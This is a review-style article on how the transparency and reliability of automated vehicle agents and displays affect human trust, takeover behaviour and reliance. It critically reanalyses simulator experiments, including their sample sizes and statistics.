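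The number of studies that included wrong advice matters more for judging reliance than the total number of studies. Neither Rajabiyazdi's summary nor Bhaskara's gives that number, and both describe overall performance without separating acceptance of correct advice from acceptance of wrong advice. A meta-analysis that combines the two can show a benefit even if transparency does not lead people to reject more wrong advice. Gegoff and colleagues knew of only two earlier experiments that had varied both transparency and reliability when they published their own in 2023. In one, with a swarm of uncrewed vehicles, transparency improved people's use of the aid at both 70 and 90 per cent reliability. In the other, with a robot squad member, the only effect was that trust rose with reliability.

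Most of the uncrewed-vehicle and ship experiments also used students. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues instead recruited 34 nautical navigators for *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* and asked them to interpret information from an autonomous system. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft count this study among those of experts that generally support transparency, but also cite it when warning designers to take care where decisions are urgent.

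### A simulation without people

Hani, Margondai and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Machine*, report large benefits from transparency in automated driving, but they tested it on 24,000 modelled users, each making 1,000 decisions, rather than on real people. When the modelled assistant gave its confidence, reasons and uncertainty, the gap between users' trust and the assistant's actual reliability shrank by 42.5 per cent. The researchers also report a 38 per cent fall in "overtrust errors", meaning acceptances of wrong advice.

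The researchers wrote the rules by which the modelled users gained and lost trust, so these figures are not evidence about how drivers behave. For example, they set trust to fall about three times as fast after an error as it rose after a success. Modelled users who received no explanations hardly changed their trust over 1,000 decisions, whereas real drivers in the simulated Seattle lost trust after unexplained false traffic reports. Hani and colleagues call for experiments with people to validate the model.

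Some of the reported error counts are also impossible under the researchers' own definitions. The advice was correct 73 per cent of the time on average, and users without transparency followed 17.6 per cent of it. For every 1,000 recommendations, they must therefore have rejected more than 550 correct ones, but the article reports only 16.3 such errors per 1,000 decisions.

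## Talking agents in conditionally automated cars

The aids for ships and uncrewed vehicles proposed a plan and waited for an answer, whereas a conditionally automated car is already carrying out its plan, so the driver relies on it by not intervening. Researchers have added spoken agents to simulated cars of this kind, mostly to explain why the driver must take over. They varied how much the agents said and, in some experiments, how much of it was true.

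### What a takeover can show

When a car issues a takeover request, a driver who takes the wheel is following the agent's advice but no longer relying on the car's driving. A driver who ignores the request may distrust the agent, or may trust the car to cope without help. The number of requests drivers obey therefore can't separate trust in the agent from trust in the car's driving. That number also varies little, because a Level 3 driver is supposed to obey every request.

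Researchers therefore also time the takeover, usually from the request until the driver brakes, steers or switches the automation off. This time alone doesn't show whether the driver trusts the system. A driver may be slow because they trust the car enough not to hurry, or because they doubt the message and look for the hazard first. They may also have been watching a film or not understood the request.

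A quick takeover is not necessarily a good one. *ELI*, an article about a conversational interface for automated cars, points out that a driver may take control without understanding the traffic or the reason for the request.

Taking over without a request is closer to rejecting advice. *LLMs in the Loop*, a 2026 survey of driver assistance based on language models, reports that detailed descriptions have led to fewer takeovers. Fewer takeovers are an improvement if drivers had been interrupting a car that was driving safely, but dangerous if drivers now leave the car in control while it makes a mistake.

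After a takeover, the simulator records how the person drives. Common measures are speed, sideways acceleration, how much the car wanders in its lane, and jerk, which is how quickly the acceleration changes. These measures are better evidence of whether the driver was ready to take over than of whether they trusted the agent.

### An agent that got some details wrong

Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, tested 30 people with an average age of about 25 in a simulator at Virginia Tech. Each person made two drives of about seven minutes. The car did most of the driving but alerted the driver when it needed help with roadworks, fog and other conditions beyond its limits. The talking agent was a small humanoid robot next to the driver.

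On the first drive, the robot announced an event or told the driver what to do, then immediately gave the reason, including what the system had recognised and how. On the second drive, a different robot gave only the announcement or instruction, and drivers could ask for the rest by saying "more information", up to twice per event. For half the drivers, everything the robots said was true. For the others, one of the three pieces of information about an event was false, which the researchers call 67 per cent reliability.

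That figure refers to details in the messages, not the share of correct recommendations (r). The researchers say the car asked drivers to take over when it met conditions it could not handle, so taking over was apparently right every time, even when a detail in the message was wrong. The experiment therefore measures only h and cannot show whether explanations lead drivers to accept wrong advice.

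Drivers obeyed 231 of 240 requests. When the agent explained everything at once, compliance did not differ significantly between the reliable and unreliable versions (p = 0.63). When it explained only on demand, drivers complied less often with the unreliable version (p = 0.035). Taylor and colleagues conclude that the full explanations made it harder for drivers to adjust their trust to the agent's reliability, which could lead them to rely on it too much.

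This conclusion rests on nine refusals, and only one breakdown of them by group fits the published test results. Five drivers given full explanations refused one request each, three in one reliability group and two in the other. Four drivers given explanations on demand also refused one request each, and all four had the unreliable agent. An exact test comparing these four drivers out of 15 with none out of 15 for the reliable agent gives p = 0.10, which is not significant. Refusing a necessary takeover is also under-reliance, so drivers who complied despite a false detail made the right decision.

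The evidence from takeover time is somewhat stronger. Timed from the end of the words "please take over", drivers took an average of 2.45 seconds with the unreliable agent and 1.54 seconds with the reliable one (p = 0.037). Giving the reason at once rather than on demand made no detectable difference. Taylor and colleagues think that drivers who had heard false details looked for confirmation on the road before acting. That is plausible, but they report no eye-tracking data to support it. With only 15 people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 1.8 seconds.

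Neither the agent's reliability nor its way of explaining significantly changed drivers' trust on a 12-item questionnaire. Drivers with the unreliable agent still rated its accuracy 4.87 out of 7, compared with 5.73 for the reliable one, so they may have missed some of the errors or not minded them much.

The two factors did interact in one measure of driving. After taking over from the unreliable agent, drivers reached a top speed of about 90 km/h if it had explained everything at once, compared with 85 km/h if it had given explanations on demand. The researchers suggest that the explanations made drivers confident, while the false details delayed them and left them less time to plan. Practice may have contributed, because the full explanations always came on the first drive, but practice alone would not explain why the difference appeared only with the unreliable agent.

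Drivers rarely asked for more information. Nine of the 30 never did, and only three asked about more than four of the events. People with the unreliable agent could therefore avoid hearing some of its false statements, which makes the comparison between the two ways of explaining harder to interpret. Eighteen people preferred to hear everything at once, though some found it distracting or said the reasons were obvious. Some also worried that having to ask could be dangerous when time was short.

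### A similar experiment with different results

An earlier experiment at the same university used almost the same design. *The Effects of Transparency and Reliability of In-Vehicle Intelligent Agents* (Zang and Jeon, 2022) analysed the drives of 25 students, using agents whose information was either 100 or 60 per cent accurate. One agent gave an instruction or a warning, such as "Pedestrian on road ahead", and immediately added why the driver should listen and how the system knew, while the other waited for the driver to ask.

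Neither the accuracy of the explanations nor the way of explaining significantly affected takeover time, trust or compliance. Compliance was lowest, at 84 per cent, when the full explanations were all true, and highest, at 100 per cent, when some of them were false. The interaction was not significant (p = 0.08), but it makes the pattern in the nine refusals reported by Taylor and colleagues seem even less reliable.

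Drivers with the less accurate agent did rate their effort higher, at 41 out of 100 compared with 26 for the others. They also scored lower (0.64 against 0.81) when the researchers paused the simulation without warning to ask what was around the car. Zang and Jeon suggest that the conflict between what these drivers heard and what they saw used up their attention.

The type of explanation and the agent's accuracy interacted only in their effect on peak sideways acceleration after a takeover. With the accurate agent, peak acceleration was higher after full explanations than after short ones (1.11 against 0.75 m/s²). With the inaccurate agent, it was higher after short explanations, though not significantly. Zang and Jeon tentatively attribute the higher value to confidence with the accurate agent and to urgency with the inaccurate one. If both confident and hurried drivers swerve harder, the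 measure is poor evidence of reliance. The researchers also tested many driving measures, so one significant result could easily be chance.

The paper offers two explanations for why inaccuracy did not reduce trust. Most of the students were new to the simulator and may have started with high expectations. The agent also told drivers about some of its own failures, such as a sensor malfunction, which may have prepared them for trouble.

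*The more you know* (Kraus and colleagues, 2019) provides some support for the idea that forewarned drivers keep their trust. The experiment measured trust repeatedly during automated drives in a simulator. Trust normally fell after a malfunction and later recovered, but it did not fall among drivers who had received more information about the system. The trust ratings cannot show whether the information taught drivers when to expect a fault, which would be a good result, or merely reassured them, in which case they might watch the car less closely than they should.

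### Three amounts of information

In both Virginia Tech experiments, drivers could eventually hear the same information from either agent. The second experiment in Zang's (2023) master's thesis, *The Effects of System Transparency and Reliability on Drivers' Perception and Performance*, instead varied the amount of information. Zang divided 53 people into three groups. One group's agent gave only SAT level 1 information, the second's added the reasoning (level 2), and the third's also added the projected outcome (level 3). Every driver tried both a reliable and an unreliable version of the agent.

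The amount of information affected takeover time, lane keeping and jerk. With a reliable agent, drivers given the middle amount of information had more cognitive trust (trust based on judging the system to be competent), reported less workload and were more aware of the situation. With an unreliable agent, the middle amount had none of these advantages.

Spoken information plausibly has a best length. A driver who hears only an instruction has to work out the reason for it, but adding the reason and a forecast means more listening, and speech can't be skimmed like text on a screen. Similarly, in the first convoy experiment, giving reasons reduced over-reliance but adding further detail raised it again.

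But the evidence for a middle amount is limited. The 53 people were split into three groups of only about 18 each. The three messages also differed in content, so the middle one may have worked because it contained a reason and no forecast, rather than because of its length. Testing a short forecast without the reason would help to separate these explanations.

The article *When more is less* almost certainly reports the same experiment as the thesis, though with 48 participants, five fewer than in the thesis. Both compare the same three amounts of information at the same two levels of reliability, and they report the same findings in almost the same words. They should therefore count as one piece of evidence rather than as a study and a replication.

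### Why reliability had opposite effects on takeover time

In Zang's experiment, drivers took longer to take over from the reliable agent than from the unreliable one. Taylor and colleagues had found the opposite.

| Experiment | Drivers | Accuracy of the information | Did each driver meet both reliability levels? | Slower takeovers with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zang and Jeon | 25 | 100% or 60% | No | No significant difference |
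| Taylor and colleagues | 30 | 100% or 67% | No | The unreliable agent |
| Zang | 53 recruited | High or low | Yes | The reliable agent |

Distrust could plausibly speed up or slow down a takeover. A driver who has noticed the agent make an error may stay alert, with their hands near the wheel, and so take over quickly, or may check the next message before acting on it, which takes time. Zang's drivers could compare the two versions and may have relaxed with the better one, whereas Taylor and colleagues' drivers experienced only one level of reliability.

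Nobody has tested this explanation, and differences in the messages or the road events could also explain the results. Eye-tracking would help test it, because drivers who were on their guard should have been watching the road before the request, while drivers who were checking should look for the hazard after it. Without such evidence, a designer should not assume that a faster takeover means more trust.

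The experiments would also be a better test of over-reliance if the car sometimes made a mistake without asking for help. Researchers could then test whether explanations made drivers more likely to leave the car in control. They could also include unnecessary requests for help, which drivers would be wrong to obey.

### Long messages and slow steering

A driver who has already taken over may have even less time for explanations. In *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, Wang (2024) tested this with 39 drivers in a simulator at Virginia Tech. While the car drove itself, the agent always described what was happening and forecast what would happen next. While the person drove, one version still gave both, another gave only the description, such as "Static obstacles in your lane ahead", and another gave only the forecast, such as "Your lane will be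 blocked in 600 feet".

The agent spoke eight seconds before the driver reached each hazard. Wang measured response times from the start of its message.

| Message while the person was driving | Average time to steer | Average time to brake | Drivers who ranked it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description and forecast | 6.15 s | 5.18 s | 21 |
| Description only | 4.89 s | 4.93 s | 14 |
| Forecast only | 4.67 s | 4.39 s | 4 |

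The steering delay was significant only when Wang compared the full message with the forecast alone. Her printed p values are about a third of what her F statistics imply, but the overall effect on steering is still significant at the usual 0.05 level after correction (p = 0.017 instead of the printed 0.006).

Wang doubts that the message's length caused the delay, because braking times did not differ significantly. But average braking time was also longest with the full message, so some drivers may have waited for the agent to finish speaking.

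Takeover times were about 7.4 seconds with all three versions. The versions differed only while the person was driving, so these times don't show whether the amount of information affects takeovers.

More than half the drivers still ranked the fullest version first. They also found the full message more helpful to their goals when the car was driving than when they were driving themselves. Long explanations may therefore suit a driver who has attention to spare but delay one who needs to act. Wang varied the amount of speech but not its accuracy, so her experiment cannot show whether the slower drivers were better at noticing errors.

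### Gains, losses and an accident ahead

A takeover message can also be worded differently without changing its meaning. It can present either the benefit of acting or the downside of not acting, a choice called "message framing". In *Effect of Transparency and Message Framing on Drivers' Subjective Perceptions and Behaviors*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested framing together with transparency in a simulator experiment at Hunan University in China. The 31 participants, whose average age was about 23, each made four drives and received a different message on each.

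| | Gain framing | Loss framing |
|---|---|---|
| Reason given | "An accident ahead, slowing down = fewer collisions" | "An accident ahead, not slowing down = more collisions" |
| No reason given | "Slowing down = fewer collisions" | "Not slowing down = more collisions" |

Drivers took over about 0.9 seconds sooner when the message mentioned the accident (p = 0.02). Framing had no significant effect on takeover time. Drivers took over an estimated 0.2 seconds sooner with loss framing, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference of nearly a second.

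Loss-framed messages did irritate drivers more, by about half a point on a five-point scale, and drivers thought less well of them. Drivers thought better of messages that mentioned the accident. The researchers had planned to study how transparency and framing work together, but report only the separate effect of each.

The stated reason may not be the only cause of the faster takeovers. When the message did not mention the accident, an experimenter pressed the brake at the same moment to imitate automatic braking. Those drivers had less need to hurry because the car was already slowing down. The analysis also appears to treat the 124 drives as independent, although each person made four of them.

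Even without these problems, the experiment would cover only correct advice, because every drive had a real accident ahead and an earlier response was always appropriate. The road was otherwise empty and drivers had nothing else to do, which probably made it easier for them to take in the reason. Zhang, Peng and colleagues leave the effects of urgency and system reliability to later research.

### Agents built on language models

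The agents in the Virginia Tech experiments spoke from scripts. A language model can answer follow-up questions, but as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published a simulator experiment that varies both how much such an agent explains and how often it is right.

Researchers have instead studied conversation for other purposes, such as countering fatigue. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) examined whether talking helped drivers on long, repetitive laps of a track in a conditionally automated car. An agent based on a language model started short conversations with them, and the researchers included takeover requests to remind them that they might have to drive.

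*LLMs in the Loop* recommends brief feedback when drivers are busy and more detail on demand. This would avoid some of the delay that Wang found with longer messages. But drivers may not ask for the detail when they need it. In Zang and Jeon's experiment, drivers requested more information at fewer than one in five opportunities, and about as often when the agent was inaccurate as when it was accurate.

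## Uncertainty displays and drivers busy with another task

A driver who is reading messages while the car drives itself is unlikely to ask for an explanation and may not notice one on a screen. This driver most needs to know when to look up. Some experimental cars therefore show how close the automation is to its limits, which is level 3 information in the SAT model. An uncertainty display in a car can warn the driver before there is any decision to make, whereas the confidence figures in the ship experiments appeared beside a recommendation people were already considering.

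An uncertainty display could let a driver do another task while the automation is working well and watch the road when it isn't. But the driver has to look at the display to notice a change, and each look takes time from the road or the other task. A driver who checks the display instead of the road may learn that the automation is having trouble but not why.

### A face and seven bars

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested a simple warning symbol in a driving simulator. All the drivers had other tasks to do and experienced both high and low automation reliability, but only some saw the symbol. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, describe the symbol as a schematic face with an uncertain expression that appeared in the instrument panel in unclear situations.

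When the automation failed, drivers who had the face symbol kept a longer time to collision (the time left before the car would hit something at its current speed). They also seemed to understand the situation better and to know more about the automation's fallibility, yet they trusted it more. Perhaps the symbol's absence reassured them. An overall trust rating doesn't show whether they trusted the car less while the symbol was on the screen, which is when lower trust would have been useful.

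In another simulator experiment from 2013, Helldin and colleagues showed drivers seven bars in the instrument panel, each representing one level of uncertainty. Kunze and colleagues report that drivers who saw the bars spent longer looking away from the road and doing other tasks than drivers who didn't, but still took over faster. This suggests that a display can free drivers' attention for other tasks without slowing their responses. Helldin's later thesis, *Transparency for future semi-automated systems*, links transparency to better performance and better-calibrated trust, but possibly also to more workload and slower decisions.

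### A heartbeat in the fog

Kunze and colleagues measured the drawbacks of an uncertainty display as well as its benefits. At Loughborough University, 34 people with an average age of 31 sat in a simulated Level 3 car for a 20-minute motorway drive. Fog reduced visibility to between about 90 and 1,000 metres. Half the drivers saw an animated heartbeat in the instrument panel, with a number that rose from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in the thickest fog. The panel also flashed red for half a second whenever the rate went up.

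Everyone did a visual search task on a tablet in the centre console, finding a target among similar shapes. Near the end, in thick fog, the car came up behind a stopped vehicle while another was passing on the right. The car requested a takeover seven seconds before it would have hit the stopped vehicle.

| | No display | Heartbeat display |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision during the takeover | 1.64 s | 2.77 s |
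| Time until the driver steered or used a pedal | 2.36 s | 2.09 s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 2.45 m/s² | 1.64 m/s² |
| Questions about the surroundings answered correctly | 49% | 68% |
| Rated effort, out of 7 | 3.7 | 5.5 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in reaction time. Drivers with the heartbeat took over more safely without reacting measurably faster, presumably because they already knew more about the traffic. The size of the benefit is uncertain, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain in time to collision is about 0.1 to 2.1 seconds. The evidence from the questions is weaker than its p value of 0.037 suggests, because the test treats all 136 answers as independent although each driver gave four of them.

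*Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust*, a dataset from another Level 3 simulator experiment, has a similar pattern. Drivers with an explanatory display controlled the car more smoothly but did not respond faster. They also trusted the car much more in every phase, which would be good only if the car deserved that much trust throughout.

In the heartbeat experiment, each of the three steps from clear air to thick fog lowered trust among drivers with the display by about 16 points out of 100, and lowered their performance on the search task by about 3.6 solutions a minute. Neither changed significantly among drivers without the display, even though they could see the same fog through the windscreen. They may not have realised that fog interferes with a car's sensors. If so, telling them beforehand might have achieved part of the benefit without a display.

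Eye-tracking results fit the changes in trust. As the fog thickened, drivers with the heartbeat display shifted about 22 percentage points of their viewing time from the tablet to the road. Drivers without it did not significantly change where they looked.

The display also made drivers work harder in clear air, when there was nothing to worry about. Those who had it solved fewer search problems and made roughly ten more glances a minute at the road and instruments, an estimate from the researchers' statistical model. Just before the takeover request, they spent 12 per cent of their time looking at the heartbeat, and in interviews they complained about having to keep checking it. Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would keep up the effort for long in a car that nearly always drives safely.

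### Failures while the display is calm

The car's only failure came when the heartbeat was at its fastest, so drivers who followed the display were watching the road at the right time. The experiment didn't test a failure while the heartbeat was slow. Drivers might then have been worse off with the display than without it, because they had learned to watch the road less in clear conditions.

Suppose a driver watches the road for two minutes of a ten-minute journey. Without a display, the driver spreads these two minutes evenly and has a 20 per cent chance of watching when a failure happens, whenever that is. Now suppose a display correctly marks one minute as foggy, but reading it takes up 72 seconds that the driver would have spent watching the road. The driver spends the remaining 48 seconds watching the road during the foggy minute.

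| | Chance of watching when the car fails in the foggy minute | Chance of watching when it fails at another time |
|---|---|---|
| No display | 20% | 20% |
| Display read at the expense of the road | 80% | 0% |
| Display read at the expense of the second task | 100% | 11% |

If q is the share of failures that happen in the foggy minute, the display improves the driver's chances when 0.8q is greater than 0.2, which means q must exceed 25 per cent. In the bottom row, the reading time comes from the second task instead, so the driver keeps the full two minutes for the road. The display then helps as long as the foggy minute is more dangerous than the average minute. The drivers in Loughborough seem to have been closer to this case, since they gave up part of the search task.

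### Interrupting the other task

A display that interrupts drivers when something changes would save them from checking it. *Enhancing driving safety and user experience through unobtrusive and function-specific feedback* (Kunze and colleagues, 2017) had already criticised instrument panel displays that drivers must regularly glance at. After the heartbeat experiment, the researchers recommended displays that people can notice out of the corner of an eye. Speech also leaves the eyes free, but long messages may have slowed drivers' steering in Wang's experiment.

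*An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of warning people who were watching a video on a head-up display, which projects images into the driver's view of the road. The first was a bar next to the video that continuously showed the automation's uncertainty. The second paused the video in uncertain situations and notified the driver. The third combined the bar with the pauses.

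According to a summary by Seeing Machines (2026), a driver-monitoring company with co-authors on the study, the pauses led people to divide their attention between the video and the road instead of concentrating on the video. Monitoring improved more when they also had the bar. The bar alone had negative effects, and people appeared distracted. Whether the bar helped or harmed therefore seems to have depended on whether drivers had another cue for when to look up, although gaze alone doesn't show how well they would have taken over the driving.

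A car can also interrupt the driver in stages, first with a request to monitor the road and then, if necessary, with a request to take over. *Understanding trust calibration in automated driving* reports two simulator experiments. Drivers trusted a car with this two-stage warning more than one that issued only takeover requests. Trust rose during the sessions and had fallen four months later, but was still above its original level. A display's effect on trust in a single session may therefore be a poor predictor of how much regular users will trust the car.

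### Combining SAT levels in a car display

Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Transparency on Driver Trust and Reliance*, tested Chen and colleagues' suggestion that people short of time can do without the reasoning. At Tongji University in Shanghai, they simulated a Level 4 car, which handles every situation within its set conditions without needing the driver to take over. They analysed data from 36 drivers aged 23 to 44.

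For the second task, drivers watched numbers on a laptop beside them and pressed a key whenever a number matched the one before it. After about 65 seconds, the car in front changed lanes and revealed a truck standing diagonally across the road. A beep sounded, and a bird's-eye video of the traffic replaced the numbers on the laptop. The video showed one group only what their own car was doing (level 1). A second group also saw the projected outcome (levels 1 and 3), and a third saw the action, the reason for it and the projected outcome (all three levels).

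Each driver met the truck twice, once with about six seconds to spare and once with about 12. The car always avoided it without help, so the researchers counted taking over as a failure to rely on the car. The numbers returned after the truck.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the second task | Higher with levels 1 and 3, and with all three, than with level 1 |
| Time spent looking at the laptop | Higher with levels 1 and 3, and with all three, than with level 1 |
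| Trust | Higher with levels 1 and 3, and with all three, than with level 1 |
| Takeovers | No significant difference (eight in 72 drives) |
| Workload | Highest with all three levels, but not significantly (p = 0.074) |

Levels 1 and 3 together did about as well as all three levels on every measure. Whether drivers had six or 12 seconds made no significant difference on any measure, so the experiment doesn't show that combining only levels 1 and 3 is especially useful in an emergency. Li and colleagues suspect the event was too simple, and some drivers said they noticed little difference between the two drives. No group saw levels 1 and 2 without level 3, so we can't tell whether projections were particularly helpful or any added information would have done as well.

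The results for gaze and the second task are also less certain than they look. Li and colleagues measured both before and after the video appeared. If the video had caused the differences between the groups, they should have been larger afterwards. But neither measure changed significantly between the two periods, and for gaze there was no significant interaction with the type of display. The groups may have differed from the start. Each had only 12 people, so a few unusually attentive drivers could have produced the differences.

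The statistical tests also treat repeated measurements of the same person as independent. A rough recalculation under the most pessimistic assumption, that each driver's scores were identical every time, gives p values of about 0.35 for accuracy on the second task and 0.25 for gaze. The true values lie between these and the published ones. The difference in trust remains significant after the same correction, with p at about 0.002. Accuracy on the second task was also around 96 per cent overall, which left little room for any display to improve it.

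Drivers in this experiment could look away from the road because a Level 4 car doesn't need them to watch. In a Level 3 car, the same shift of attention towards the second task could leave them unprepared to take over. Because the car never made a mistake, the experiment can't show whether the fuller displays made people rely on it more only when that was justified.

Hou and Deng's *Optimizing Human-Machine Interface Design Through Information Transparency in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) also varied the amount of information and the urgency, but its participants drove the car themselves. Hou and Deng compared four displays, from basic driving information to detailed instructions, and concluded that both too little and too much information made things worse. During emergency braking, average workload was 7.7 with the least information, 6.6 with the second most and 7.8 with the most.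 But people found the fullest display the most usable when another car was overtaking them. The evidence is very weak, because the article reports 16 participants in one place and 32 in another, with four people to a group, and includes no significance tests.

### Does a display help busy drivers more than idle ones?

None of these display experiments can show whether being busy changes how drivers respond to uncertainty information, because none had a less busy group for comparison. Kunze, Beller and Li each gave every driver a second task, then measured where drivers looked, how well they did the task or how they took over control.

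Without that comparison, links between trust and attention are hard to interpret. In the heartbeat experiment, drivers who trusted the car more solved more search problems, and those who glanced more often at the road and instruments trusted it less. Low trust may have made drivers look up, but seeing thick fog may also have lowered their trust.

Researchers in Leeds varied how much attention drivers could give the road. In *Driver Inattention During Vehicle Automation*, Louw, Kountouriotis and colleagues (2015) varied how distracted drivers were in a simulated Level 2 car before a possible collision. In Louw and Merat's *Are you in the loop*, an opaque screen hid the road from some drivers, and others had a visual task as well as the screen. Drivers with only the screen looked around more than those with the task, who kept their eyes in a narrower area.

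Once the screen had gone and an alert signalled that the automation was uncertain, all the drivers looked at the road in a similar way. Louw and colleagues (2016) report that such differences in gaze disappeared within three seconds. That is encouraging, but three seconds is almost half of the seven seconds Kunze's drivers had to avoid a crash. Drivers may also take longer to understand the traffic than to look at it. These experiments compared ways of keeping drivers busy, so they don't show which display would have helped the most distracted drivers.

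In *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019), drivers with better support for situation awareness waited longer before taking control and used the extra time to do better on a second task. Waiting was sensible if they understood how much time they had, but not if the display had only reassured them. Self-reported trust was only weakly related to how long they waited.

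### Adapting transparency to the driver

If a driver's need for information varies, the car could adjust the display. It would first have to estimate how much the driver trusts it and how busy the driver is, neither of which it can observe directly. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) approached this problem with a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for making a series of choices when the state of the world is partly hidden and each choice may change it.

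They developed the model with a computer game in which people searched 15 buildings on each of three missions. A robot inspected each building first and recommended light or heavy armour. A search took about seven seconds in heavy armour and three in light, but anyone who met gunmen while wearing light armour lost another 20 seconds.

Believing a false report that a building was safe added 16 seconds (23 instead of seven), while doubting a correct one added four. The ratio of these losses, k, is 4, so by the rule r > k·(1 − r), people should follow a "safe" report only if it is right more than 80 per cent of the time. When the robot reports gunmen, following it wastes at most four seconds, so cautious people and people who follow the robot will usually make the same choice about armour.

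The least transparent version of the robot gave only its finding and recommendation. The next added a bar showing how much danger its sensors had detected, and the most transparent version gave still more information. In the model, a person's trust and workload are each either high or low, with trust affecting only whether they follow the recommendation and workload affecting only how long they take to respond.

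The calculation starts with a probability, b, that the person's trust is high. Suppose people with high trust accept a share a₁ of recommendations and people with low trust a share a₂. If the person rejects one, the new probability is

**b′ = b·(1 − a₁) / [b·(1 − a₁) + (1 − b)·(1 − a₂)]**

With invented values of b = 0.5, a₁ = 0.95 and a₂ = 0.60, a rejection lowers the probability of high trust from 50 to about 11 per cent. An acceptance raises it only to about 61 per cent, because people with low trust often accept recommendations too. The model updates its estimate of workload in the same way, using response time.

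Next, the model predicts how each available display would change the person's trust and workload. The researchers estimated these effects from people's behaviour in the game. The effects depend on the display, whether the robot reports gunmen and whether its previous recommendation was right. If a detailed display would move 30 per cent of people from low to high trust and keep 90 per cent of those already at high trust there, the probability of high trust in the example would rise from 11 to about 37 per cent. The system makes this prediction for each display, works out the likely effect on performance in current and later decisions, and chooses the best display. It then observes the person's response and repeats the process.

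Akash and colleagues tested three such strategies with people as well as in calculations, and compared them with a robot that did not adapt. They report that adapting the transparency can improve how well the person and robot perform together. But the task was a search game with a clear choice at every building, so the result is not evidence that the method would help drivers.

The model's assumptions would also need checking in a car. Someone may refuse advice because they have noticed an error, not because they generally distrust the system, and may respond slowly because they are checking carefully. More importantly, the model includes no direct effect of workload on whether people follow advice, so it leaves out the possibility that busy people accept more wrong advice because they have no time to check it. That possibility is one of the main reasons for adapting the display.

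Akash, Jain and Misu proposed a version for cars in *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation* (2020). A Level 2 car doesn't offer a separate recommendation for each decision, so the system has to infer trust and workload from other signs, such as whether the driver leaves the automation on. A display that helps in the search game by drawing people's attention could do harm in a car if it draws their eyes away from the road.

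More recent work continues to improve the estimates. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) used bodily signals to predict drivers' trust from moment to moment, but concluded that the predictions were not yet good enough for real use. *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025) and *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (2026) are also about predicting or estimating the mental states of people in automated cars.

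Even an accurate estimate of a driver's trust and workload would not determine what the car should show. The GPT-4 assistant that Xiang and colleagues tested in 2025 already tracked gaze and road conditions, yet in heavy traffic drivers did more non-driving tasks with it than with plain alerts. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a driving experiment in which a car adapted its explanations to the driver's estimated trust and workload and researchers recorded separately how drivers responded when the automation was right and when it was wrong.

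## Passengers of automated cars: explanations that are wrong or very detailed

An automated car can explain its actions at the right moment and still give the wrong explanation. For example, it may brake properly for a pedestrian but announce a cyclist. Nobody needs to intervene, because only the explanation is wrong, although a passenger may wonder what else the car has misread. If the car instead recognises and announces the pedestrian but brakes too late, the driving is wrong and somebody should brake at once.

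The agents in the Virginia Tech simulator sometimes gave false details with takeover requests that drivers were right to obey. Similarly, in the experiments with passengers, the car always drives correctly and only the explanations vary, so leaving the car in control is always the right decision. These experiments can measure whether people accept good driving (h), but not whether they would accept bad driving (f). Most of them also recorded what people said they would do, not what they did.

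### Wrong explanations of correct driving

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people in the United States short videos of a simulated automated car. The participants' average age was 24, and many were students. Each person watched nine scenes, such as a pedestrian crossing in fog or another car cutting in, and saw each scene three times with different explanations. The explanation appeared on the dashboard, and a computer voice read it aloud.

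When the car slowed for a pedestrian, the accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." A second version gave the wrong reason by replacing the pedestrian with a cyclist. A third, "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road," also got the action wrong. The researchers discarded three of their 27 scenes because the car had driven imperfectly in them.

| Measure | Type | Accurate | Wrong "why" | Wrong "what" and "why" |
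|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car, out of 10 | Rating | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | Stated choice | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation, out of 10 | Rating | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Confidence in the car's driving, out of 10 | Rating | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

Every difference between versions was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Participants' stated choice is the closest measure of reliance, but they weren't sitting in a car and had no controls. Preferences can also differ from performance. In a 2015 simulator experiment by Koo and colleagues, which Kaufman and colleagues cite, drivers preferred to hear only the "why" but drove more safely when they heard both parts.

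A wrong reason alone lowered confidence in the driving by about 1.5 points, more than it lowered comfort. The fall in confidence surprised the researchers because people had watched the same driving each time.

Making the reason wrong worsened results on all four measures more than then making the action wrong too. The first mistake may do the most harm whichever part it affects, so this doesn't show that reasons matter more than actions. No version paired a wrong action with a correct reason, because the researchers considered that combination implausible. They still advise designers to get the action right first. Participants rated the two parts almost equally important (3.96 and 3.91 out of 5).

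Participants saw every scene three times, which probably made the mistakes more obvious and may have exaggerated their effect. Every version included an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none.

Participants could catch these mistakes because the pedestrian was in plain view and they had nothing to do but watch. In other fields, people often miss such errors. Kaufman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to believe a system even when its explanations were wrong. A passenger reading a book would have no reason to doubt the explanation "a cyclist is crossing the road".

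### Risk, trust and expertise

Participants also rated how risky each scene was and how hard it would be to drive. With difficulty held constant, each extra point of risk on the ten-point scale lowered comfort by 0.43 points and the share who would rely on the car by about 7 percentage points. With risk held constant, each extra point of difficulty raised that share by 6 percentage points, perhaps because people doubted they could do better themselves. The separate effects of risk and difficulty are uncertain, because the two ratings were closely related (r = 0.69) and there were only 24 scenes.

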